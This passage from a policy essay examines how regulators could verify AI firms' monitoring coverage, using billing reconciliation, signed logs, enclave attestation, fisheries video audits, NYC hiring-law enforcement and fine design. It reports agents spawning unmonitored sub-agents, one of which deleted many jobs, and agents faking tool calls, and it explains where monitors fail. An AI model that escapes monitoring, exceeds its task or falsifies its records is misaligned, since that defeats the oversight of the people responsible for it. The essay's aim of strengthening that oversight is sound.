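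Incident reports are more useful when they show a case the monitor missed. rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started sub-agents that no monitor covered. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff discovered the problem. A rule should require firms to log every harmful case that someone found before the monitor did, explain why the monitor missed it, and add similar cases to the seeded set.

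Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would avoid the bias in reports, but Anthropic considers it impractical for people to do this at its scale and a potential privacy problem. It is also slow. If the invented firm's monitor misses four harmful agent sessions a day, a team reading 100 random unflagged sessions daily would find a harmful one about every 25 days. A stronger AI monitor could reread a larger sample and pass on only what it flags. Anthropic did something similar after the contractor incident. Staff read 62 of the transcripts that a model had flagged, plus 30 chosen at random from Anthropic's red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately ask for harmful content.

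### When the right answer comes late or never

Measuring the recall of hiring software requires knowing which rejected applicants should have passed. The employer sees only how the people it hired turned out, so the software can look accurate while rejecting good candidates. One remedy is to interview a small random sample of the people the software would reject. If 10 of 50 such applicants turn out to be qualified, about 20% of rejections are mistakes, give or take 11 percentage points. Employers may object to the cost, but nobody can measure this kind of error without these interviews or something similar.

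Delayed outcomes can also distort measured accuracy. In payments, it can take months to learn whether a decision was correct. If a provider counts every transaction without a complaint as correct, its newest decisions will always appear the most accurate. The provider should calculate accuracy only for decisions old enough to have known outcomes, and present anything more recent as provisional.

For a statistical test of bias, the equivalent of recall is power, the chance that the test detects a real gap between groups. In the earlier example, 30% of one group and 24% of another pass. With 300 applicants from each group in a quarter, a standard test at the 5% level has a 38% chance of detecting that gap, so even a provider that examined every decision would usually find no significant difference. Combining four quarters raises the chance to 91% but delays the result by a year. A provider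 that reports no significant difference should therefore also state the smallest gap its test could reliably detect.

Average accuracy can hide the failures that matter most. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, describe a system with 87% average accuracy that does well on routine tasks and fails unpredictably on complex ones. In something close to a seeded test, they also planted errors of five types, at four levels of difficulty, in made-up accounting documents and had an early-stage AI system process the documents in 220 runs. Their monitors produced more than 10,000 findings, but these did not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together obscured everything else.

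Fixed rules then sent only 243 of the findings to people, about one in 43. That would save reviewers much time, but the reduction doesn't show that the planted errors were among the 243. The data are synthetic and come from a single system with known faults, and most of the team works for one company, Reins AI. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to treat a large number of flags as evidence that a monitor works.

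### Requiring performance or only operation

A rule that covers only how a monitor operates, such as a requirement to examine 99% of agent sessions within an hour, is easy to check against server records, and a firm can tell in advance whether it complies. However, a firm can comply with such a rule even if its monitor detects nothing.

A rule that sets a minimum level of performance, such as escalating at least half of all seeded cases, is closer to what the regulator wants. The firm can choose whether to meet it with a better monitor, better filters or more reviewers. If the test runs under normal staffing, the rule is also hard to meet by flagging everything, because reviewers would have too many flags to check and would miss the seeded cases among them.

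Such a rule is only as demanding as its test. Two firms that each score 80% on their own test cases may differ greatly in how much their monitors detect, and a firm that could be fined for a lower score has a strong incentive to write easier cases. Regulators also have no accepted test to adopt. Rao and colleagues describe validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as "nascent", and list how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question.

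For now, the regulator should probably set a fixed coverage figure, require end-to-end seeded tests with published results, and set a low performance floor for blatant cases only. A monitoring process that misses half of the blatant cases is broken by any standard, so the realism of the test cases matters less. The regulator could raise the floor for a class of use once outside assessors maintain a shared, regularly renewed set of test cases for it. Firms should also repeat the test after any major change to the monitor, its threshold, its filters or the size of the review team.

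For hiring software, the rule could require a 90% chance of detecting a gap of 6 percentage points within a year. Providers with few applicants couldn't meet that requirement with one employer's data. They would have to combine results from several employers that use the same software, or tell their customers they don't know whether the software is fair.

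## Verifying the reported figure

A developer supplies both numbers used to calculate its coverage figure, the number of sessions its monitor examined and the number it should have examined. The table lists ways to check them, from the cheapest to the most intrusive.

| Check | What it can prove | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the monitor's log with billing or token records | How many sessions are missing from the log | Use that neither system records, and log entries for sessions no monitor read |
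| Tamper-evident logs and signatures | Nobody has changed a record since a given time | Records that were false from the start |
| Hardware attestation | A particular version of the monitor ran | Sessions that never reach the monitor |
| Outside re-examination of a random share | The firm's results are right for most sessions | Missing recordings, or a few carefully chosen omissions |
| Assessors inside the firm | The systems behind the figure work as the firm describes | Restricted access, or a right to withdraw |

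### Two counts that should match

Suppose a firm billed customers for 1,000,000 sessions last month and reports that its monitor examined 99% of them, but the monitor's log holds only 940,000 sessions. Even if the monitor examined every session in the log, coverage was only 94%. The firm may have calculated its 99% as a share of the log, in which case true coverage was about 93%.

Billing records are useful here because a firm that leaves sessions out of its bills loses revenue, and customers complain about charges for sessions that never took place. These records already exist. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each request. A regulator can compare totals without reading any conversations.

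Some mismatches have harmless causes. A bill may list requests while the monitor counts sessions, or the two systems may assign a session that runs past midnight to different days. The firm should give each session a single ID that both systems use, so that an inspector can trace it from one to the other.

A firm could make the totals match by adding 60,000 duplicate entries, so the inspector should also draw 300 billed sessions at random and look for each one in the monitor's log. If all 300 are there, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of billed sessions are missing, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to a clean monitoring result. If 6% were missing, as in the example, about 18 of the 300 would be absent. Tracing a second sample from the log back to the bills would reveal invented entries.

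A few missing sessions don't prove a breach. If a firm is missing exactly 1% of its sessions, a sample of 300 would have three missing on average, and none missing only about 5% of the time. Seven or more would be unlikely to occur by chance. One to six is inconclusive, and the inspector should draw a larger sample. In a sample of 3,000, 40 or more missing sessions would be about as strong a sign of a breach as seven in 300.

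Each class of use needs its own sample. If 1% of sessions are agent sessions, a sample of 300 sessions across all uses contains about three of them.

Token counts can reveal what kind of session is missing. If the 60,000 missing sessions make up 6% of sessions but 30% of billed tokens, they average nearly seven times as many tokens as the logged ones and are probably agent sessions. The inspector has to allow for the repeated text in agents' prompts, but Ansari notes that providers already count tokens reused from earlier requests separately.

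A log entry still doesn't prove that a monitor read the session. If the monitor is a language model, its token use is a rough check. A monitor that supposedly read 10 billion tokens but has usage records for 4 billion can't have read everything. This check doesn't work for a linear probe, which uses no tokens of its own.

The comparison is weakest for a developer's own agents, because no customer pays for their sessions or checks the bill. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR finding that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal computing. An inspector could compare the tokens on record with what the servers could have produced, but that estimate would be very rough because servers can sit idle. Electricity use won't help soon either, since Ansari found no provider that measures it for individual requests.

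OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to Ansari. An annual audit like the one in Illinois's SB 315 could still compare a year's totals, but the auditor could not reread most of the sessions counted in those totals. Firms should draw the sample every month and keep those sessions until the auditor has seen them.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

A firm that expects to fail the comparison could add the missing entries before the inspector arrives. A tamper-evident log lets the regulator detect this. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each new entry and the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes, removes or inserts an entry, every hash after that point changes. If the firm sends its latest hash to the regulator every hour, the regulator can recompute the hashes from the full log at an inspection and compare them with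 the ones it has kept.

The firm can still rewrite the last hour's entries before it sends the hash. It can also enter a false result, which the log then protects just as it protects true ones.

A digital signature shows who made a record. The signer computes a code from the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that it can confirm the source when a customer's software sends the reasoning back. Google does something similar for Gemini's reasoning and tool calls. For Gemini 3 Pro, it rejects a customer's next request if a required signature is missing. OpenAI and Amazon don't sign individual tool calls, according to Ansari.

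These signatures protect a provider against customers who alter records. They are less useful to a regulator, because outsiders can't yet verify them without relying on the provider. In a coverage check, the firm under inspection holds the secret key, so its signature proves only that the record came from the firm.

A signature also can't correct a record that was wrong to begin with. In the Hugging Face incident, agents faked some of their tool calls, so even transcripts that OpenAI had signed immediately would not all have matched what the agents did. A rule should therefore require a second record from a system the agents can't write to, such as the network equipment that carries their requests. An inspector could then check the network records for connections that have no matching tool call in the transcript.

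### Proving which monitor ran

Some processors can run software in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, which protects the software from the rest of the machine. The processor can also prove to an outsider what it is running. For a monitor, this would work as follows:

1. An outside assessor tests one version of the monitor, including its alarm threshold, and computes a hash of it.
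2. The firm loads that version into the enclave.
3. The processor computes its own hash of whatever the firm loaded, and signs it with a key that is tied to the chip.
4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

If the firm had switched to a cheaper model or raised the threshold, the hashes would differ, so the check covers some changes that lower detection without lowering coverage. It doesn't show that all sessions reached the enclave, so the regulator still needs a separate count. A stricter design would run the main model and the monitor in the same enclave and hold back each reply until the monitor had stored a result.

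Ansari expects this kind of attestation to take two or three years to reach ordinary AI services. Google already offers enclaves for general computing, and Nvidia documents a version for its AI chips, but none of the four providers offers enclaves for requests to its models. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology.

Two stronger methods are probably five to ten years away. An output certificate would tie each reply to the request, the model and the enclave that produced it. A zero-knowledge proof would show that a particular model produced a reply without revealing the model or the request. Producing such proofs for the largest models is still far too slow and expensive.

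### Whom the technical checks would stop

Ansari rates whether a method is ready for use separately from how well it withstands adversaries, because a method can be ready and still fail against a determined opponent. He considers four roles: the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it, the user, and someone who modifies it by further training. Each can have low, medium or high resources, which gives twelve kinds of adversary. The table gives his ratings for the methods relevant to coverage. Where a row adds up to less than twelve, the method doesn't apply to the remaining adversaries.

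| Method | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Now | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Signed tool calls | Now | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Enclave attestation | 2 to 3 years | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Output certificates | 5 to 10 years | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 5 to 10 years | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Signed tool calls look like the strongest method. They are adequate against any user and against deployers with low or medium resources. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, none of the twenty methods in the full taxonomy is adequate, and 17 are inadequate. Signed tool calls are only partially adequate in that case because a state might be able to compromise the provider's keys.

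A developer that runs its own model already has the keys, so it doesn't have to compromise anyone else's. For a coverage check, even a small developer is therefore closer to Ansari's strongest deployer than its resources suggest. A regulator that relies on signatures should make sure someone outside the firm holds a record the firm can't alter, such as the hourly hashes or a second count.

The ratings are also one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty methods for readiness and agreed on five. One of the two disagreements was over signed tool calls, which the second rater thought were less ready. A rating of "now" means only that some commercial version exists, not that it would satisfy a regulator.

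### Video audits in British Columbia

Cryptography can protect a record, but somebody still has to check whether it is true. Fisheries managers in British Columbia check by filming everything and reviewing a sample of the footage.

In 2006, the province's fishing industry and the Canadian government introduced full monitoring for boats that catch groundfish, such as halibut and rockfish, with hooks or traps. Each boat has a quota for each main species. A skipper who is short of quota for one species may be tempted to throw those fish back and leave them out of the log. Many boats had a crew of one or two, and the industry considered an observer on every trip too expensive.

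Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk (2009), in *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates*, describe the system that replaced observers on nearly all trips:

1. The skipper records how many fish of each species come up each time the crew hauls in its gear.
2. Cameras film every haul, while sensors on the winch and a satellite tracker record when and where it takes place.
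3. Independent contractors count and weigh the fish when the boat unloads.
4. Within two weeks, reviewers watch the video of a random 10% of the trip's hauls, and at least one, and count the fish themselves.
5. If their counts are close enough to the skipper's, the log becomes the official record for the whole trip.
6. If not, the skipper may have to pay for a review of all the video, and for an observer on the next trip.

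Cameras can miss a skipper logging a fish honestly and dumping it later, so contractors compare the number of fish unloaded at the dock with the number in the log.

In the year to March 2009, the fleet made 1,274 trips, and reviewers watched 2,968 of about 25,000 hauls. *Monitoring bycatch* (Stanley, McElderry and colleagues, 2009) gives the totals for yelloweye rockfish, a species managers were worried about. For the reviewed hauls, skippers had logged 8,099 fish and reviewers counted 8,101.

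That match is partly luck, because the errors in the two regions almost cancelled out. Skippers in the outer coastal region logged 44 fewer fish than the reviewers saw, and those in the inner region logged 42 more. The outer region's error was still only about 0.6%. The inner region's was 17%, but it came from overreporting.

The reviewed hauls also gave an independent estimate of 71,666 fish for the whole catch, compared with 72,384 in the logs and 72,152 at the dock. This is weaker evidence than the haul-by-haul comparison, because the estimate's 95% range runs from about 52,000 to 94,000. The estimate alone could not have ruled out a true catch 30% above the logged one.

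Skippers could in theory exploit the tolerances by logging 5% too few fish and then dumping another 5% before unloading. Fishers who helped design the system predicted that few would try. They said that passing the audit honestly was hard enough, and that hiding even a few fish would raise the risk of paying for a full review. The results are consistent with this, but nobody ran the system without the review charge for comparison.

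The main weakness is missing video. Reviewers missed their 10% target on 9% of trips, down from 15% in the first year, and 6% of trips had no review. Equipment failed, slime covered lenses, and some skippers failed to switch the system on, especially in the early years. When reviewers couldn't use the video of a selected haul, they picked another haul from the same trip. A skipper who smeared the lens before a bad haul could therefore have kept that haul from being reviewed. Reviewers noticed no suspicious patterns, but at first they did not systematically record why video was unusable.

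The whole system cost about Can$2.6 million a year, and the industry paid roughly three quarters of that. Archipelago Marine Research (2011), the contractor that runs the audits, put the cost of monitoring with the 10% audit at about 3% of the value of the catch. Reviewing all the video would raise that cost by about 150%, which implies roughly 7.5% of the catch's value, and using observers would raise it by about 300%, which implies roughly 12%.

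The evidence has some limits, since the detailed results cover one species in one year and the second study's team included staff from the fisheries department and from Archipelago. But the design has lasted. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The commercial groundfish integration program* still describes a 10% audit and a possible full review at the skipper's expense.

A regulator's own coverage figures need checking too. *Fisheries Failure*, by the conservation group Pacific Wild, summarises a 2023 audit of Canada's fisheries by the Auditor General. According to Pacific Wild, in 60% of the cases where the fisheries department claimed to have met its dockside monitoring targets, it either couldn't prove the claim or had missed the target.

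### Copying the audit for AI

In an AI version, the developer would store every agent session and the monitor's result. After the month ends, an outside reviewer would draw a random sample of sessions and run a separate monitor on it. If the results differed by more than a set tolerance, the developer would pay to have the whole class re-examined.

The sample size needed depends on the problem the regulator wants to detect. The invented firm has 300,000 customer agent sessions a month, and a sample of 1,000 would be plenty to detect a monitor that skipped 5% of them. But if the firm falsified the results of 50 embarrassing sessions, a sample of 1,000 would have a 15% chance of including at least one, while a 10% sample would have a 99.5% chance. If the reviewer's monitor adds 25% to the cost of each session it reads, a 10% sample adds 2.5% to the cost of running the agents. The sampled records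 would have to be unaffected by the firm's edits, or the reviewer would only be checking what the firm had left in them.

Harmful sessions are harder to count than fish because two good monitors will classify borderline cases differently. The reviewer should therefore begin with facts that don't require judgement: whether the record is complete, whether the monitor received all of it, and when it stored a result. Comparisons of what counts as harmful need a wider tolerance. Stanley and colleagues report that working out how to score the comparisons took up much of the design work in British Columbia.

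An AI rule should also be stricter about missing records. If the developer can't produce a selected session, the reviewer should count it as a failure instead of drawing another session. Sessions under zero data retention need an exception, since the developer has only the monitor's result.

The fishers wanted each other monitored because they could buy and sell quotas, and a quota is worth little if competitors can secretly exceed theirs. AI developers have less direct reason to care whether a rival's coverage figure is accurate, so AI regulators may lack this advantage. Even the fishers, once the system was working, suggested cutting the audit rate from 10% to 5% and thought skippers with good records had earned lighter review. A regulator should expect AI firms to ask for less auditing too.

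### Assessors inside the company

An outside reviewer can test the records a company hands over, but may not know which other records exist. Embedded assessments are meant to solve this by giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the company's offices. Banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses already have on-site inspectors.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have access to systems, staff and documents together. To verify coverage, evaluators could read the rules that assign sessions to weak or strong monitors, check on the live system that those rules work as written, and ask engineers which tools are not yet connected to monitoring, since some gaps may not be documented. Evaluators could also keep the sealed list for seeded tests.

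Outside review has already found agent traffic that a developer's monitoring did not cover.

Two assessments of this kind had taken place by September 2026. METR's three-week test at Anthropic covered only part of the company's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research then went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They planned two days on site but stayed for six. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, mostly using AI agents that were often unreliable. The computing for the analysis cost about $400,000. They couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

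After both assessments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access. As of September 2026, neither promise was legally binding. Their value will depend on terms such as who picks the evaluators and what they may see and publish.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, because monitoring systems change so often that findings soon go out of date. They want detailed public reports at least every quarter. A company could redact sensitive details, but not findings that merely look bad, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to government if they remained unresolved.

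Embedded assessments would be excessive for most firms. A provider of hiring software, for example, can use a count and a random sample to show how many decisions its test included. Few organisations are qualified to do embedded assessments, so it makes sense to reserve them for the developers whose internal agents could do the most damage.

### What METR's pilot left to the companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how much verification depends on the terms agreed with the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one on what METR could disclose, and then published a joint report that the companies had no right to veto. METR's embedded test at Anthropic was a separate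 project, though the joint report includes some of its findings.

METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to hold companies firmly to account. Any company could have left without public notice any time before it approved the release of its private information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

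METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these admissions don't show that any of them are wrong. But a regulator comparing firms' coverage would need evaluators who are free to make those comparisons.

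Silent withdrawal would be especially damaging to coverage figures. Suppose five firms start an assessment, and their true coverage is 99%, 98%, 97%, 80% and 60%. If the last two leave without anyone knowing they took part, average coverage in the published report would be 98% instead of about 87%, even though every figure in the report would be accurate. Publishing the participants' names at the start would at least make a withdrawal visible.

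Voluntary assessment also puts the firms that agree to it at a disadvantage. Evaluators may find problems that damage a company's reputation, and a court can order the release of their reports. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, which had to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A competitor that refuses evaluation avoids that risk, but it would lose this advantage if the law required every large developer to host evaluators.

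## Writing the clause and enforcing it

New York City's Local Law 144 clearly states how often audits must happen. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to pay for an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool. Few employers appear to have done so, but the city wrote the law in a way that makes it impossible to tell how many broke it.

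### A yearly audit that few employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

That is about 5%, but it isn't a compliance rate. An employer with no report might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It may also have paid for an audit and kept it private, or posted it where nobody could find it. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, which the study calls "null compliance." The sample also covered only the law's first months and consisted mostly of employers that recruit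 Cornell graduates.

The uncertainty comes from the law's definition of a hiring tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its decisions. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, explains that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. Of the 26 employers that answered the study's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those companies can check whether they are right.

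The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good. Audits report an impact ratio, which is a group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. The hiring software in the earlier example, with pass rates of 24% and 30%, has a ratio of 0.8. US regulators treat anything lower as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

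Those clients may have acted rationally. Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit a low ratio, but a published one could help someone win a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fine.

### How the city looked for violations

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline might not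 have helped much, since applicants rarely know whether a covered tool assessed them.

The department reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The choice of companies was arguably a bigger weakness than the quality of the review. All 32 came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the review could not have found an employer that published nothing.

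The department replied that it had limited resources and had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though its methods were unlikely to find such evidence. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. A coverage rule should state explicitly that the enforcing agency has this power.

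The department has since grown. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans for 71 more staff and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. More staff will help with the audits that employers post, but they still can't easily tell which employers that haven't posted an audit must do so.

*Null Compliance* recommends defining the law's scope by what a tool does, for instance by covering any tool that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data. An AI coverage rule can likewise cover every system whose server records show access to tools, whatever the firm calls the product. Any firm that claims an exemption should have to file a signed statement with its reasons. A firm that files neither a coverage report nor an exemption statement has then broken the rule, and the regulator can find it by comparing the filings with a list of companies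 that sell AI services.

### How large a fine has to be

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one side decides how much to check and the other decides whether to obey. In its simplest form, a firm obeys if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a firm would save $1 million by skipping monitoring, and the regulator would detect this 5% of the time. For the expected fine to outweigh the savings, the fine must exceed $1 million / 0.05, or $20 million.

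*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies the same logic to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If a ticket costs €4 and the fine is €80 (invented prices), inspectors have to check more than 5% of passengers to make fare dodging unprofitable. In practice, Munich's inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspects this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised them.

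In the ticket example, passengers who are caught pay the fine but not the fare. If the regulator also takes back the firm's $1 million, the firm keeps its gain only in the 95% of cases that go undetected, so the fine has to exceed $19 million to deter it. Taking back the gain matters more when detection is more likely. At a 50% chance of detection, it lowers the necessary fine from $2 million to $1 million.

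Better detection reduces the necessary fine much further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects eight of a firm's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding any particular fault is 8/20 × 0.8 = 32%, which would cut the $20 million fine to about $3.1 million. Auditing once a year for three years raises the chance to 69%, if the auditor doesn't overlook the same thing every year.

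In the paper's model, detection matters more than the size of the fine because getting caught also brings other losses. Doubling the chance of detection doubles both the expected fine and the other expected losses, while doubling the fine raises only the expected fine.

Existing penalties look small by this standard. Local Law 144 allows up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuous violation. That wouldn't offset a saving of $1 million even if detection were certain. The law also doesn't specify whether a violation is one tool, one applicant or one job posting. California's SB 53 has a similar problem. It allows up to $1 million per violation, so the maximum for a monitor that is off for 20 days could be $1 million or $20 million, depending on whether a court counts one violation or one per day. A coverage rule therefore has to define what counts as one violation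 as carefully as it defines a session.

### What the formula leaves out

For the fine to deter a firm, the firm has to believe the 5% chance of getting caught, and most firms can only guess what their chance is. A firm with $5 million in assets can't pay $20 million, so raising its fine above $5 million adds no deterrence. A manager who cuts the monitoring budget may also collect a bonus and leave before the firm is fined.

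The formula also assumes that violations are deliberate. Avenhaus notes that passengers who forget their pass don't change his results much. Accidents matter more for AI monitoring, where several known gaps came from a wrong setting or an unconnected tool. A fine can lead a firm to look for such faults, but only if looking isn't itself expensive.

Wrongful fines weaken deterrence too. If the regulator fines 5% of firms that skip monitoring but also 1% of firms that comply, complying lowers a firm's risk of being fined by only four percentage points, so the fine has to rise to $25 million.

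Finally, the formula compares the fine with the firm's gain and leaves out the harm to everyone else. Skipping the monitor on one dangerous agent might save $1,000. A fine just above $20,000 would make that unprofitable on average, but it seems far too low if the agent could wipe a hospital's records.

Regulators respond to incentives as well. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an auditor that pays a cost for each check and gains only from catching something. They designed the model for training AI systems, but its logic also applies to an agency with a tight budget. At the point where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the auditor checks with probability

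gain from misbehaving / difference in reward between passing and failing an audit.

A harsher penalty therefore leads to fewer checks. The rate of misbehaviour stays the same because it depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. This balance is unstable in the model, so it is not a reliable forecast, but a legislature could plausibly cut the inspection budget after two years with few incidents.

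The rule can guard against this by setting a minimum number of audits. In another of Avenhaus's models, an inspector who credibly commits in advance to strict enough checking can bring about full compliance, whereas some cheating remains when neither side commits. The regulator should announce how many audits it will carry out but keep the dates private. Avenhaus also reports that inspectors should concentrate on the areas where there is most to gain from cheating. At the invented firm, that means agent sessions, which cost far more to monitor than conversations.

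### Firms that look harder find more

Suppose two firms each have 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 20 are harmful, and both have monitors with a recall of 0.8. One firm examines every session and finds 16 harmful ones. The other examines a random 1,000 and finds one or two. If the regulator publishes these numbers without the coverage figures, the firm that examines every session looks about ten times as dangerous.

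A fine of $10,000 for each harmful session found would cost the careful firm $160,000 a day and the careless one about $16,000. If the fine were instead $100 for each session by which a firm falls short of monitoring 99%, the careful firm would pay nothing. The careless firm, 8,900 sessions short, would pay $890,000.

Penalties under a coverage rule should depend on gaps in coverage, not on the number of incidents found. A firm should still face consequences for ignoring the incidents it finds. A firm that flags an agent copying customers' passwords and leaves it running has done much worse than one that fails to monitor a session.

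A regulator can also treat an unusually low count as a reason to investigate. New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does this with sick leave, according to National Law Review's *NYC Employers* (2026). National survey data showed that 46% to 63% of workers with paid sick leave used it, so the department regards much lower use as evidence that an employer is discouraging it, but looks for other evidence before bringing a charge. If comparable firms find 20 harmful sessions per million and another finds only one, the regulator could order a seeded test of that firm's monitor. The regulator shouldn't fine the firm on the low count alone, because the firm may just have a safer model.

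Connecticut's SB5 gives employers a modest incentive to test automated hiring tools for bias. From October 2027, evidence of anti-bias testing can count when someone brings a discrimination claim over such a tool (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Testing doesn't give the employer immunity, but the results can help its case as well as hurt it.

### Protecting what firms report about themselves

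Some US regulators go further and reduce or waive penalties for problems that firms report themselves. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic audits can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It generally has to disclose the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

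A drafter shouldn't copy this policy word for word. It covers only violations that a company discovers voluntarily, so it excludes anything found through monitoring that the law requires. A coverage rule makes monitoring compulsory, so the same wording would protect almost nothing found through it.

US aviation has protections closer to what an AI rule would need. Airlines can join a programme to analyse data from routine flights for problems such as unstable landings. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't use those data to punish the airline or its crew, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In a separate programme, pilots and other staff report their own mistakes, and a committee that includes the regulator decides how to respond. That programme doesn't protect crimes or intentional disregard for safety either.

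It is hard to tell how much either approach improves safety. A large number of disclosures may mean that firms are looking harder, or only that they are reporting minor paperwork errors and withholding the rest. Airline accidents became much rarer in the decades when these programmes spread, but aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems also improved. The case for protection rests more on the incentives than on a measured effect.

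The main objection to protecting firms that report their own monitoring gaps is that it can also protect wrongdoing. A manager could switch off the monitor for three months to save money, hear that an audit is coming, and report the gap the day before. To prevent this, the protection should apply only to gaps that the firm reports soon after finding them and before the regulator asks. It shouldn't cover deliberate shutdowns or repeated failures with the same cause. The firm should also repay what it saved, or it would profit from every gap it later reported. The protection should apply only to the fine for missing coverage, so that a customer whose files an agent deleted can still sue.

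### Responses short of a large fine

A regulator whose only tool is a $20 million fine may hesitate to use it for a faulty setting that hid 400 sessions from monitoring. Smaller responses are easier to use early. The steps below are examples.

| What happened | Response |
|---|---|
| The firm reports a first shortfall itself | It repays what it saved and has 30 days to fix the cause |
| One audit sample disagrees with the firm's figure | The regulator draws a larger sample before deciding on a fine |
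| The regulator confirms a shortfall that the firm didn't report | A fine, and weekly samples for six months |
| No monitor is working for a high-risk class | The firm blocks irreversible actions until one is |
| The firm falsified or hid records | A higher fine, a direct feed of counts to the regulator, and possible personal liability |

The second step protects honest firms. If each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an accurate report, 12 independent audits have a 46% chance of producing at least one false flag. Burnat and Davidson tested a stricter threshold that corrects for the number of audits, which limited false flags but took longer to catch some kinds of misreporting. If a flag triggers a second look, the auditor can keep the more sensitive threshold.

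More frequent audits also make the next violation less profitable, because they raise the chance of detection. A direct data feed raises that chance more permanently. In September 2026, New York City announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over alleged violations of the city's delivery worker laws. WilmerHale reports that DoorDash must also set up a monitoring system through which workers can send trip information directly to the city. An AI developer that had falsified its coverage could similarly have to send the regulator session counts straight from its servers.

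The limit on use is the only one of these steps that reduces danger while the monitor is down. It also costs the firm money immediately, so the firm has a strong reason to maintain a backup. A 30-day correction period should therefore never suspend the limit.

Personal certification gives managers a reason to report accurately even if they expect to leave before the company is fined. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers make a senior safety employee formally accountable for responding to outside evaluators' findings. A coverage rule could also require that employee to sign each report and penalize them for knowingly signing a false one. Regulators sometimes pursue individuals, as when New York City sued the company Motoclick and its chief executive in January 2026 over unpaid minimum wages.

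An executive who is liable only for what they know may prefer not to know much, so the signed statement should list the checks they made, such as comparing the report with the server counts and asking the monitoring team about known gaps.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is for the invented firm, and its numbers are starting points for a drafter to adjust. The clause uses the earlier definitions of session, class and examination, and assumes that a legislature has given the regulator the power to make such a rule.

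1. *Scope.* "This rule covers every AI system that the firm hosts, including systems used only by its staff and systems under test. A firm that claims an exemption must file a signed statement of its reasons and an estimate of the use it excludes."

The statement prevents the kind of silence that made Local Law 144 unenforceable. The most likely failure is that the firm moves risky work to a customer's servers or to a subsidiary that doesn't host anything under its own name.

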